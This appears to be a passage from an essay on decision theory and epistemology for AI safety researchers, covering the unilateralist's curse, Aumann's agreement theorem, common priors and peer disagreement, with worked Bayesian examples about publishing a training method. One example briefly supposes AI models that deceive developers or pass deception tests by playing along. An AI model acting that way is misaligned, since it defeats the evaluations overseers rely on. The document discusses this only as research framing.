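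A colleague who also started at 50% would have moved to 75% and published after a favourable signal, or moved to 25% and held back after an unfavourable one. She is responsive, meaning that different evidence would have led her to a different choice, so her restraint shows that her signal was unfavourable.

A colleague who started at 10% would have held back whichever signal she received. A favourable signal would have raised her credence only to 25%, and an unfavourable one would have lowered it to 3.6%. Because the colleague's restraint doesn't depend on her signal, the lone optimist can't use it to improve her own estimate.

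A favourable signal triples the odds that the project is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. The lone optimist starts at even odds, which her own signal raises to 3 to 1. Each responsive colleague who holds back then divides the odds by three:

| Responsive colleagues among the four | Odds that the project is good | Lone optimist's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
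| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |

In every row she wants to publish and four colleagues don't, so the rows would look the same to an observer. Yet she should be fairly confident in the top row and almost give up the idea in the bottom one. Even one responsive colleague is enough to remove her reason for publishing.

Whether a colleague is responsive depends on her prior and the strength of the evidence. With 75% accurate signals and equal stakes, people with priors between 25% and 75% are responsive. If the signals were 95% accurate, the range would be 5% to 95%. The colleague who started at 10% would then have reached 68% on a favourable signal and published, so her restraint would be strong evidence against the project. This is presumably why the footnote mentions accurate signals. Researchers who disagree about threat models in AI safety are less likely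 to be responsive, because the available experiments seldom settle which one is right.

The five researchers in the earlier example had credences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in threat model A, and each would publish only above two-thirds. Suppose these were their credences before each ran a separate experiment, which had a 75% chance of pointing to the right threat model. The most confident researcher gets a result that favours A, so her credence rises to 92%, but the other four hold back. A favourable result would have taken the researcher at 0.3 only to 56%, and the one at 0.4 only to the two-thirds threshold, so neither would have published either way. But the researchers at 0.5 and 0.6 would have reached 75% and 82%, so their restraint shows that their results went against A. Taking those results into account lowers the most confident researcher's credence from 92% to 57%, which is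 below two-thirds, so she should hold back too. If those two researchers had started at 0.2 instead, they would not have published whatever their results, and their restraint would have given her no reason to hold back.

The optimist will rarely know her colleagues' priors this well. Suppose she thinks each of the four has a 50% chance of being responsive. Each colleague then had a 62.5% chance of holding back if the project was good and an 87.5% chance if it was bad. Four abstentions lower her credence that the project is good from 75% to 44%, so even uncertain evidence of this kind can change her decision.

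Colleagues may also be silent because they are busy, have lost interest, or never noticed that the method could be published. If each of the four has only a one-in-five chance of having considered the question, and would have been responsive if she had, the optimist's credence should fall only to 66%. Counting everyone who could have published would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Four people who discussed the method at length and decided against publishing it are much better evidence than a hundred who might have read about it.

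A colleague's past behaviour can help show whether she is responsive to evidence. Someone who usually publishes her work but has withheld this method probably saw something that worried her, whereas someone who has opposed publishing every such method for years would probably have opposed this one whatever her evidence. The optimist could also ask what result would have changed her colleague's mind, which may be possible even when the method itself is too sensitive to discuss. If no realistic result would have, the colleague's restraint gives the optimist no further evidence about the method.

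The colleague may still be right. If she had good reasons for starting at 10%, her low prior might itself be a reason for the optimist to reconsider, depending on where it came from. Somebody who holds back because she wants a different outcome may be just as unresponsive to evidence, although she isn't estimating the same thing.

If the optimist has a stronger prior, it takes more evidence to change her decision, but she still shouldn't ignore other people's evidence. If she had started at 90% instead of 50%, her favourable signal would have raised her credence to 96%. Three responsive colleagues who held back would bring it down to 50%, and a fourth would bring it down to 25%.

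All these figures assume that the colleagues acted naively. If they were already allowing for the unilateralist's curse, they might have held back despite favourable signals, so their restraint would be weaker evidence. In the equilibrium with 15 researchers, one person's silence multiplies the odds by 0.92, rather than by one-third. A community that followed the principle of conformity would therefore learn less from its members' silence.

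The calculation also treats each colleague's signal as independent. If four responsive colleagues relied on the same misleading experiment, all four would have held back. The optimist should then count them as one, which leaves her at 50% rather than 3.6%. If they relied on two experiments, she should be at 25%.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Researchers who rely on the same model can also share its mistakes, which limits Armstrong's claim that the curse "bites harder" where conclusions depend heavily on models. Larger errors strengthen the curse, but having fewer independent opinions can offset some of that effect.

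Suppose again that V* = −1 and that five researchers could act. Their errors have a standard deviation of either 1 or 2, and are either separate or shared within two schools of thought, one with three members and one with two. The table also gives the results for a majority vote among the five:

| Probability that the harmful project goes ahead | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
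| Anyone can act, five separate errors | 58% | 84% |
| Anyone can act, two schools | 29% | 52% |
| Majority vote, five separate errors | 3% | 17% |
| Majority vote, two schools | 16% | 31% |

Two schools with the larger errors are slightly less likely to cause harm than five separate researchers with the smaller errors. With three such schools, the chance of harm would be 67%, higher than with the five researchers.

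The comparison also depends on how harmful the project is. With V* = −2, five separate errors of standard deviation 1 give an 11% probability that somebody goes ahead. Two schools with errors twice as large give 29%, so the curse is worse for this project. With V* = −0.5, the same change lowers the probability from 84% to 64%. Somebody is quite likely to misjudge a mildly harmful project anyway, so having fewer separate opinions matters more than having larger errors. A very harmful project usually goes ahead only if somebody makes a very large error, and the wider spread makes such errors far more common. Armstrong was writing about rare and extreme disasters, which are closer to the very harmful case.

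Members of a real school of thought don't share all their errors. Two researchers who both expect AI systems to deceive their developers may disagree about whether a particular method would help. When members share only some of their errors, the probability lies between the figure for two schools and the figure for five separate errors. If they shared every error, they would all want to publish at the same time, so none of them could be a lone optimist.

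A majority vote is still much safer than letting anyone act alone, but shared errors remove part of its advantage. A vote works well when a few people make mistakes and the rest outvote them. If five people's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the vote goes wrong only when at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. If three of the five belong to one school, they outvote the other two whenever that school is wrong, which happens 16% of the time. The vote is then no more reliable than asking one member of the larger school, and adding people to that school would not make it more reliable.

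Bostrom and colleagues say that majority voting will tend to reduce a group's systematic bias if its members' biases are at least partly independent. Armstrong gives an example in which the biases may not have been independent. Some virologists deliberately made influenza viruses more dangerous to study them. When challenged about the risk, they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by researchers with closely aligned priorities. Such reviewers could have caught ordinary mistakes but were less likely to catch a mistake that followed from priorities they shared.

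### Do people reason this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the jury model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's, in which each person had private information about the right verdict. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous, and some could discuss the case before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions about individual votes, but group decisions matched the theory less well.

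But people might vote against their own information for other reasons. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that some may vote to convict because they don't want to be the one who lets the defendant go. Others may misjudge how the rest of the group will vote. Either kind of participant could vote as the theory predicts without working out what her colleagues' votes would imply.

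Esponda and Vespa therefore replaced the other voters with two computers. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and one ball is drawn at random. The computers see its colour, but the participant doesn't. All three then vote for red or blue, and the participant wins $2 if the majority is right. She knows how many balls of each colour are in the jar and what rule the computers follow. In one version, both computers always vote red if the ball is red. If the ball is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and otherwise votes red.

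In this version, the participant should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and she wins whatever she does. Her vote can change the result only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. She doesn't have to do any difficult arithmetic or guess what another person is thinking.

Over 45 rounds, Esponda and Vespa varied the number of red balls and the computers' rule, and swapped the colours in some rounds. After several rounds, 79% of the participants who received no feedback still failed to vote strategically, compared with 50% of those who received detailed feedback after every round. The published paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), reports the overall range as 50 to 80%, depending on feedback.

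Participants did much better when they saw the computers' votes before voting. If one computer had voted red and the other blue, participants only had to notice that this could not have happened with a red ball. Just 22% failed to do so. Esponda and Vespa then asked the people who had succeeded to play the original version, in which they had to imagine the computers' votes because they could not see them before voting. This time, 79% of them failed.

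Another version suggests that the difficulty is not specifically about what other people know. The computers' votes no longer depended on the ball's colour, but at least one computer always voted red. The participant won if anyone voted for the right colour, so she needed to vote blue, because a red vote was already certain. In this version, 65% of participants failed.

Other evidence is mixed. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many participants in jury experiments behaved as if they understood when their votes would matter. This held under several changes to the rules, but participants largely failed under one other, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues, in which companies bidding in US federal auctions seem to have allowed for the winner's curse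 remarkably well. Companies that bid repeatedly have experience and a strong incentive to avoid losing money.

An alignment researcher deciding whether to publish has little experience of this kind and may never find out whether her decision was right. She has to reason much as participants did in the first part of the experiment, imagining that her colleagues have held back and working out why. If she found out what they had actually decided, her problem would be more like the version that most participants solved. But those participants knew exactly how the computers would have voted on a ball of the other colour, whereas she would still have to ask whether her colleagues would have published if their evidence had been better.

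## Must reasonable people with different priors come to agree?

A researcher who starts out giving a project only a 10% chance of doing good may decline to pursue it, whatever the evidence. A lone optimist then learns nothing about the evidence from her colleague's restraint, but she may still worry about the 10% itself. If reasonable people can start from different priors and keep them, she can accept that her colleague has a different starting point. If they can't, at least one of the two has made a mistake, and the optimist has no obvious reason to think it was her colleague.

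A 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people, assumes that they have the same prior. It therefore can't show that people with different priors must agree. It does show which disagreements honest discussion should remove, and so how much of a lasting disagreement must come from different priors.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) shows in *Agreeing to Disagree* that "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree." If two people have the same prior for everything relevant and revise their credences by Bayes' rule, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

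Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on. For example, an event becomes common knowledge between two people if both are present and see each other there. Aumann says that people who trust each other make their credences common knowledge by telling each other what they are. Bostrom and colleagues include common knowledge of each other's rationality among the conditions for agreement. They also point out that whatever makes it hard to share data, such as the need to keep a discovery secret, can make it hard to share honest credences too.

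The proof starts from all the possibilities that the common knowledge of two people, Alice and Bob, leaves open. Alice's private evidence narrows these down in one of several ways. Since her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same, say 70%, whichever way her evidence turned out. The credence that her prior supports on the common knowledge alone is an average of her credences in these cases, so it is also 70%. By the same reasoning, Bob's credence must equal the one that his prior supports on the common knowledge alone. He has the same prior as Alice, so his credence must be 70% too.

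Alice and Bob can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely possibilities. Suppose they are explanations of an AI model's strange behaviour, numbered 1 to 4, and the model is safe if the right explanation is 1 or 4. Alice's test shows whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob's test shows only whether it is 4. The right explanation is in fact 1, so Alice's result leaves 1 and 2, and her credence that the model is safe is 1/2. Bob's result leaves 1, 2 and 3, so his is 1/3.

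Alice and Bob can each work out the other's credence. Alice knows that the explanation isn't 4, so Bob's credence must be 1/3. Bob knows that Alice's credence would be 1/2 whatever her test showed. But he doesn't know that she knows his credence, because he can't rule out that her result was high. If it was, she would think it possible that he had identified explanation 4 and was certain the model was safe.

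Now they state their credences aloud, although each already knows the other's. Bob says 1/3. Alice then says that hers is still 1/2, so Bob can rule out explanation 3. If 3 were correct, his statement would have ruled out 4 for her, and she would now be certain that the model was unsafe. Bob therefore moves to 1/2 as well, and they agree.

### The same evidence with different priors

Suppose Alice and Bob each run an experiment with a 75% chance of pointing to the right threat model. Alice's result favours threat model A, and Bob's goes against it. If both initially gave A a 50% probability, Alice moves to 75% and Bob to 25%. When they announce these figures, each can infer the other's result. The two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so both return to 50%.

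If Alice had started at 80% and Bob at 20%, they would still have disagreed after sharing their results. Alice's result triples her odds from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%. Bob's result divides his odds by three, from 1:4 to 1:12, or 8%. When they share everything, the two results cancel, and they return to 80% and 20%. Sharing removes the disagreement that came from their evidence, but leaves all of the difference between their priors.

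Any further result that both of them see, and read in the same way, multiplies their odds by the same number. Alice's odds will therefore always be 16 times Bob's. This matters less and less if the evidence keeps pointing the same way:

| | Both start at 50% | Alice starts at 80%, Bob at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| After their own experiments | 75% and 25% | 92% and 8% |
| After sharing the two results | 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% |
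| After two more shared results for A | 90% and 90% | 97% and 69% |
| After five more shared results for A | 99.6% and 99.6% | 99.9% and 98% |

In the earlier example, where publishing a training method gains 10 if A is true and loses 20 if it isn't, a researcher should publish if her credence in A is above two-thirds. Two more results for A would raise Bob's credence above two-thirds, so he and Alice would both publish even though their credences still differed. Different priors therefore matter most where shared evidence is scarce, as it is for most threat models.

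Alice can infer Bob's result from his 8% only if she knows his prior. He might have started at 20% and had a result against A, or started at 2.7% and had one in its favour. Researchers who share only their current credences could easily misjudge each other's evidence, and would do better to report their priors and results separately.

Even people with the same prior may not be able to tell how much evidence another person's credence is based on. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss it four times, and Alice gets three heads while Bob gets one. Alice's credence that the next toss will be heads is two-thirds, and Bob's is one-third. But they would have the same credences if each had tossed it only once, with Alice getting heads and Bob tails. Alice would move to 50% if she knew that Bob had tossed the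 coin four times, but only to 57% if she knew that he had tossed it once and got tails. Since neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own. Aumann's theorem implies that they would still eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised credences, because each revision reveals a little more about the evidence behind it.

### How much discussion would it take?

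Aumann showed that credences must be equal once they are common knowledge, but not that conversation would make them common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when two people with the same prior take turns announcing and revising their credences. They summarise the result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) as showing that such a dialogue always ends in agreement.

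Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct dialogues in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences for any chosen number of rounds, and then suddenly agree. Each repetition rules something out, as Alice's did in the example of the four explanations, even though an observer would think the two people were stuck.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have used all their evidence. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each has a credence of 50%, whatever they see. They agree from the start and learn nothing by announcing their credences, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, announcing credences rarely leads to a different answer from sharing the evidence, and a single exchange is usually enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024)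 gives a condition under which people who nearly agree must also be near the answer they would reach by pooling their information. Roughly, each person's information must be less useful the more the other already knows. The coins fail this condition because seeing one is useless without knowing the other.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people are right. *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of this literature by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), describes two scientists who consider seven possible laws of nature and want to know whether some claim is true. The claim is false, but both initially give it a probability of 75%. Each runs a different experiment, which moves one to 86% and the other to 71%. They then exchange credences until both reach 78%. They reasoned perfectly but ended up further from the truth because their evidence happened to be misleading.

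One might still think that real people disagree because full agreement would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this but proved something close to the opposite. For two people with the same prior to bring their credences within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need exchange only about

1/(δε²)

messages, up to a constant factor. To get within ten percentage points with 90% probability, that is on the order of a thousand messages, and each can be as short as two binary digits. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows. Larger groups need more messages, but the number still doesn't depend on how much the members know.

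Working out what each message implies is much harder. Aaronson describes a procedure that would let people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners so well that nobody could tell them apart by their conversation. But the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and the value of that expression in this example is a billion. Aaronson admits that this is not practical, though he expected later work to improve on it. Nobody could follow the procedure, so his results don't show that actual researchers with the same prior would agree after a long talk. But they do make it less plausible that a lasting disagreement is due simply to a lack of time to share everything.

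People can't make their credences common knowledge in the strict sense either, because that requires endless levels of each knowing what the other knows. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) defines an approximate version. If two people with the same prior have approximate common knowledge of their credences, the gap between those credences can't exceed a limit that depends on how good the approximation is. The theorem therefore still roughly holds when common knowledge is slightly imperfect, and a large disagreement that remains after a long and frank discussion needs some further explanation.

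### From agreement in belief to agreement in action

Researchers in a unilateralist situation often learn only what their colleagues decided, not the credences behind the decision. This can be enough for them to reach agreement if they share a prior and an estimate of the stakes. Bonanno and Nehring describe an extension to expected values in which, if Alice and Bob share a prior, it can't be common knowledge that Alice expects a project to be worth at least some amount while Bob expects it to be worth less. If that amount is zero, it can't be common knowledge that they disagree about whether the project does more good than harm.

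Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions in general. Bonanno and Nehring explain this result with a story about two detectives from the same police school who investigate a murder separately. Because of their shared training, they would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. Before making an arrest, they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but not why. If these plans become common knowledge, they must both plan to arrest the same person.

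*Agreeing to disagree* (Tarbush, 2011) sets out the conditions for agreement. The two people must be "like-minded", meaning that they would make the same decision given the same information. Their decisions must also satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle. By this principle, if a detective would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, she should arrest him without testing it.

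Some sensible-looking rules don't lead to agreement. Bonanno and Nehring report an objection by Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum, who imagine two detectives with three suspects, A, B and C. The rule is to arrest nobody until you have ruled out at least one suspect, and if you have ruled out exactly one, to arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. One detective has ruled out C and plans to arrest A. Her colleague has no clues and plans no arrest. When he hears her plan, he can't tell whether she has ruled out B or C, so he still has no grounds for an arrest. They follow the same rule, know each other's plans, and still disagree. Alignment researchers might follow a similar rule, such as never publishing until they have themselves excluded some particular danger. The problem doesn't arise for someone who publishes whenever the expected value is positive, because that rule satisfies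 the version of the principle that the theorem needs.

People with different values are not like-minded. In an earlier example, two researchers both gave threat model A a credence of 0.6 but made different choices about publishing, because one thought misuse would do twice as much harm as the other thought. If they had shared all their evidence, neither could learn anything about the threat model from the other's choice. The theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree about publishing, however long they talk.

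The same mathematics applies to bets. Bonanno and Nehring note that two people with the same prior who care only about their average winnings can't have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet with each other. An offer to bet reveals that the other person has evidence for the opposite view, and the two should revise their credences until the bet no longer appeals to one of them. If their priors differ, both may still want to bet after sharing all their evidence. If Alice's credence in A is 80% and Bob's is 20%, each expects to win $6 on average from an even $10 bet on whether A is true. If researchers have shared everything they know about a question and still want to bet, they probably have different priors, or at least one of them thinks the other is reasoning badly.

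### Can you keep a prior that came from your training?

So the argument depends on whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann concedes that his own theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, often strongly. But he thinks the evidence isn't conclusive, because these people may also suspect each other of systematic biases, such as disregarding unpleasant information.

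In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argued for shared priors in a different way, by asking what a person should believe about how she came to have her prior. If you learned that your firm conviction that fleas sing was the result of an experiment on your brain, keeping that conviction would seem irrational. Hanson thinks the same may apply to more ordinary causes. If you were more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited a different gene from your parents, it might be just as irrational to remain more optimistic.

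To make this precise, he imagines what Alice would have believed before she had any prior, when she was still uncertain which prior she would get. He calls these beliefs her pre-prior. His condition, pre-rationality, is that her actual prior should be what she would get by taking her pre-prior and updating it on the fact that she and everyone else received the priors they did. If q is her pre-prior, P is her prior, P′ is Bob's, and E is any claim about the world, then

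q(E, given that Alice has P and Bob has P′) = P(E)

If the two had received each other's priors instead, the same condition would require

q(E, given that Alice has P′ and Bob has P) = P′(E)

Suppose Alice thinks that swapping the priors would not have changed how likely E is. Then the left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) = P′(E). She therefore can't consistently have a different prior from Bob's while thinking it was an accident which of them received which prior.

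Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If each blames the disagreement on priors, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where one was more likely. He must also believe that the other astronomer's prior tracks the truth only so far as it is correlated with his own. It seems unlikely that genes and upbringing would shape their priors in this way.

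Many alignment researchers could tell a similar story about themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob applied to the same two research groups, and a coin toss decided who went where. Members of Alice's group usually end up 80% confident in threat model A, and members of Bob's group 20%. The coin toss had nothing to do with how AI systems behave. If Alice learned things in her group that Bob doesn't know, such as experimental results, those are evidence she can share with him. But if she is still more confident than Bob after they have shared everything, Hanson's argument implies that she can't justify the difference by pointing to where she trained.

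Hanson's argument doesn't determine which credence Alice should adopt. Pre-rationality requires only that she would have the same credence whichever group she had joined, and that credence need not be a compromise of 50%. Hanson also doesn't assume that everyone has the same pre-prior. Alice could say that her group is better than Bob's at forming beliefs about AI, and Bob could say the reverse. They would then disagree about where their priors came from, which is the kind of dispute named in the paper's title. That might be progress, because they could compare the two groups' past predictions. But if Alice's group has the better record, Bob should treat that as evidence too and move towards her credence.

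If Hanson is right, priors can produce something very like the unilateralist's curse. Of the five researchers with credences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in threat model A, only the last would publish. If these credences are priors they got from teachers and friends, by processes unrelated to whether A is true, then the researcher at 0.8 is willing to publish because of an accident, much as a bidder may win an auction because his expert happened to guess high. If all five should have the same credence, and it is two-thirds or less, none should publish. Their average credence, for instance, is 0.52, which would make publication worth −4.4. The analogy with the curse is imperfect, because the common influences on a research community might push everyone's prior in the same direction.

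Few people seem to have taken up the argument. Twelve years later, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson said that journals had rejected the paper eight times before one published it, and that it had received only 17 citations. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later discussion of the argument, calls it "not clearly right", but says that it would strongly support common priors if it were. One difficulty is that nobody ever had a pre-prior. Alice has to imagine herself without any of her present opinions, and it isn't obvious that this imagined person's beliefs should constrain her own.

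Aaronson raises this kind of objection, but he first presents the case for common priors. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers, we can go back to a time before the teachers influenced them, when their priors were presumably the same. Their apparently different priors would then be the result of different experiences. If we keep going back, we eventually reach their genes, and it seems odd to trust an opinion more because your own genes produced it.

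But Aaronson ends up rejecting the idea of a common prior, partly because he can't see what would determine it. Shared human genes can't, since someone who didn't yet know she was human would have no reason to think differently from an extraterrestrial. Some writers suggest that logic could determine it, by giving higher probability to whatever a shorter computer program could produce, but the answer would then often depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Aaronson also doubts that we acquire all our beliefs by updating on evidence. He suggests that Sunday school teachers partly give children a prior about religion, rather than evidence for revising one they already have.

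Aaronson considers a person's prior part of who she is. Shakespeare's Julius Caesar believes that he will be safe on the Ides of March, and someone who thought otherwise would not be Caesar. Aaronson doesn't say that every prior is rational. He replies to Hanson that there is "a tremendous gap between empathizing with someone else's perspective and adopting it". Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it.

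This is a reasonable defence of Alice's having her own opinion, but it helps her less in deciding whether to publish. Caesar was mainly risking his own life. If Alice publishes the training method, other people will bear the consequences, and it would be strange to tell them that she took the risk because she would otherwise have been a different person. She could still argue that the prior is a good one, but then she needs a reason that doesn't depend on its being hers, which is what Hanson was asking for.

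In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person's probabilities and utilities both come from her choices. Morris (1995) asks why economists, who readily accept that people can want different things, have been so unwilling to accept that people's probabilities might also be personal. On the view that they are, Alice doesn't violate any rule of rationality merely by having a prior that came from her training.

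The comparison with preferences is limited, though, because a threat model is a claim of fact, whereas if Alice likes spinach and Bob doesn't, neither need be wrong. Savage's theory concerns whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, and both Alice's and Bob's might be. That wouldn't make their credences equally accurate, or ensure that Alice does good by acting alone on hers. Morris's question is a good reason not to call Bob irrational, but it doesn't settle Alice's question of whether publishing would be a mistake.

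Accepting different priors also doesn't mean that researchers can ignore each other. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which takes up Morris's approach, argues against the view that "anything can happen" once people have different priors. The 80% and 20% in the earlier case are a simple counterexample. Alice and Bob still have to take account of each other's results, and if Bob's prior is close enough to the threshold for publishing, his decision is still evidence about what he has seen.

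### Evidence that people read differently

People with different priors will usually come to agree eventually if they see enough evidence, as long as neither of them completely rules out the truth and they agree about how likely each observation would be on each threat model. Five shared results for A brought Alice to 99.9% confidence in A and Bob to 98%.

The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the question can leave people with substantially different credences after they have seen an unlimited amount of the same evidence.

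A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose researchers run a long series of tests for deception on AI models. Alice and Bob are both 99% sure that, in the long run, 75% of the tests will be positive if threat model A is true and 25% if it is false. They assign the remaining 1% to other rates, in case the tests don't work as they expect. After thousands of tests, the rate settles at 60%.

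Their main hypotheses, 75% and 25%, are now both untenable, so what they should believe depends on how they had divided up the 1% they reserved for unexpected rates. Alice might have thought a rate of 60% three times as likely if A was true as if it was false, because some deceptive models would pass the tests. Bob might have thought the reverse, because harmless models would often play along with an artificial test. If both started at 50%, Alice will end up 75% confident in A and Bob 25%, and more tests at the same rate won't change this. They would have ended up with the same beliefs even if they had been surer of the tests and reserved only one part in a million for unexpected rates, as long as they had divided it in the same proportions.

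If they had started at 80% and 20%, the same tests would have moved them further apart, to 92% and 8%. If they had both thought a 60% rate equally likely either way, the tests would not have changed their estimates. In each case they would have seen the same data, reasoned correctly, and hidden nothing from each other.

Evidence can still help. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when a small uncertainty about the evidence produces only a small disagreement. In the example, a long-run rate of exactly 75% would have settled the question for both Alice and Bob, because both had expected that rate if A was true. The problem arises when they see a result that neither had clearly predicted. This seems common in AI safety, because researchers have to judge future systems by testing present ones, and the same test result can suggest that a model is dangerous or that the test was unrealistic.

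Alice may therefore have learned from her research group both how likely threat model A is and what would count as evidence for it. The second lesson is harder to correct, because if everyone around her reads ambiguous results as signs of deception, each new result will seem to confirm what the group already thought. The same could happen in reverse in Bob's group. Hanson's challenge applies here too, since Alice would have learned to read the results differently if the coin had sent her to the other group.

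### What real arguments look like

Real arguments rarely go as the theorem predicts. In an example from Aaronson, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice thinks the chance is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to move a little when he hears her figure, perhaps to 10% or 15%. But if they are both rational and have the same prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average. His new figure might be higher or lower, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict that he will be less confident than she is.

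Alignment researchers can use this as a check on their own disputes. If Alice can reliably predict that Bob will hear her reasons and still be more sceptical than she is, then either they have different priors or they don't fully trust each other's honesty or judgment. She can't tell from this alone which of these is true, or who is mistaken.

The argument about RLHF was partly like this. Christiano and his critic roughly agreed on how much the release of ChatGPT had increased investment in AI, but not on how many weeks sooner advanced AI would arrive as a result. Estimating that required them to imagine how companies would have behaved if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and they drew different conclusions from the same public facts. One exchange between two people is weak evidence about researchers in general, and the two might have moved closer if they had talked for longer. Still, we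 would expect this kind of disagreement if they had different priors about how AI progress responds to investment, or read the evidence about it differently.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, Alice and Bob could each write down, before an experiment, how many times as likely they think each possible result is if A is true as if A is false. If both write three for a positive result, they interpret the experiment the same way and only their priors differ. If Alice writes three and Bob writes one-third, a positive result will push them further apart, so they should discuss the experiment's design before running it. This is much harder to settle afterwards, when each knows which interpretation would support their existing view.

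If only their priors differ, Alice and Bob can also work out what would change Bob's mind. He starts at 20% and needs two results in favour of A to pass the two-thirds threshold. Alice, at 80%, would publish now, but she could agree to run two more experiments first and publish only if both favoured A. If A is false, there is a 94% chance that at least one experiment would count against it and prevent a harmful publication. If A is true, there is a 44% chance that at least one would count against it, and they would then have to run more experiments or give up a beneficial publication. Whether they should make this agreement depends on how long the experiments take and how much harm the delay would do, but neither has to adopt the other's prior to accept it.

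## Should a researcher give weight to peers with a different worldview?

Suppose five researchers have shared all their evidence about threat model A and still disagree. Alice has a credence of 0.8 in it, while Bob and the three others have 0.4. Alice already has the others' evidence, but she may wonder whether the disagreement itself is a reason to doubt her judgment. Hanson approached this question by asking where people's priors come from. Most philosophers have asked how to treat an epistemic peer, meaning someone about as well informed and reliable as oneself on the question.

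### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Alice works out in her head that each person owes $43, and Bob gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks that Alice should become less confident in her answer and give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. This is an example of conciliationism, the view that people should move their credence towards a peer's when they learn that the peer disagrees.

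Elga (2007) defends a strong form of it, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Before Alice thinks a question through, she can estimate how likely she is to be right if she and Bob end up disagreeing. If her estimate is 50%, it should still be 50% when they do disagree, unless she has learned something about the circumstances, such as that Bob was half asleep.

Elga argues for this by imagining that two friends, Alice and Bob, judge a long series of horse races without ever hearing the official results. If Alice could be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times and could conclude that she was the better judge. But she can't learn who is better just by comparing Bob's opinions with her own.

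If the five researchers regard one another as peers, the simplest way to give their opinions equal weight is to average them:

(0.8 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.48

As before, publishing the training method gains 10 if A is true and loses 20 otherwise. Alice's estimate of its value therefore falls from +4 to 4.8 − 10.4, or −5.6. The other four researchers' estimates rise from −8 to −5.6. All five estimates are now negative, so nobody wants to publish.

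Alice would change her mind even if she gave her own opinion a good deal more weight than each colleague's. Her credence would stay above the two-thirds threshold for publishing only if she gave herself more than two-thirds of the total weight, or over eight times as much as each colleague.

Elga points out that the equal weight view doesn't always mean averaging. If Alice and Bob both start at 50% and each reach 70% because of separate experiments, sharing their results should take them both to about 84%. Averaging makes more sense when people judge the same evidence differently, as they do here.

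### Does it matter who judged the evidence well?

On the steadfast view, Alice may keep her credence if her evidence supported it. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defends a moderate relative of this view. In one of his examples, two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. The equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5, although one judged the evidence correctly and the other badly misjudged it. In another example, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people reach 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference puts them both at 0.8. Kelly finds it hard to believe that this is now a reasonable credence, since both people misjudged the evidence to begin with.

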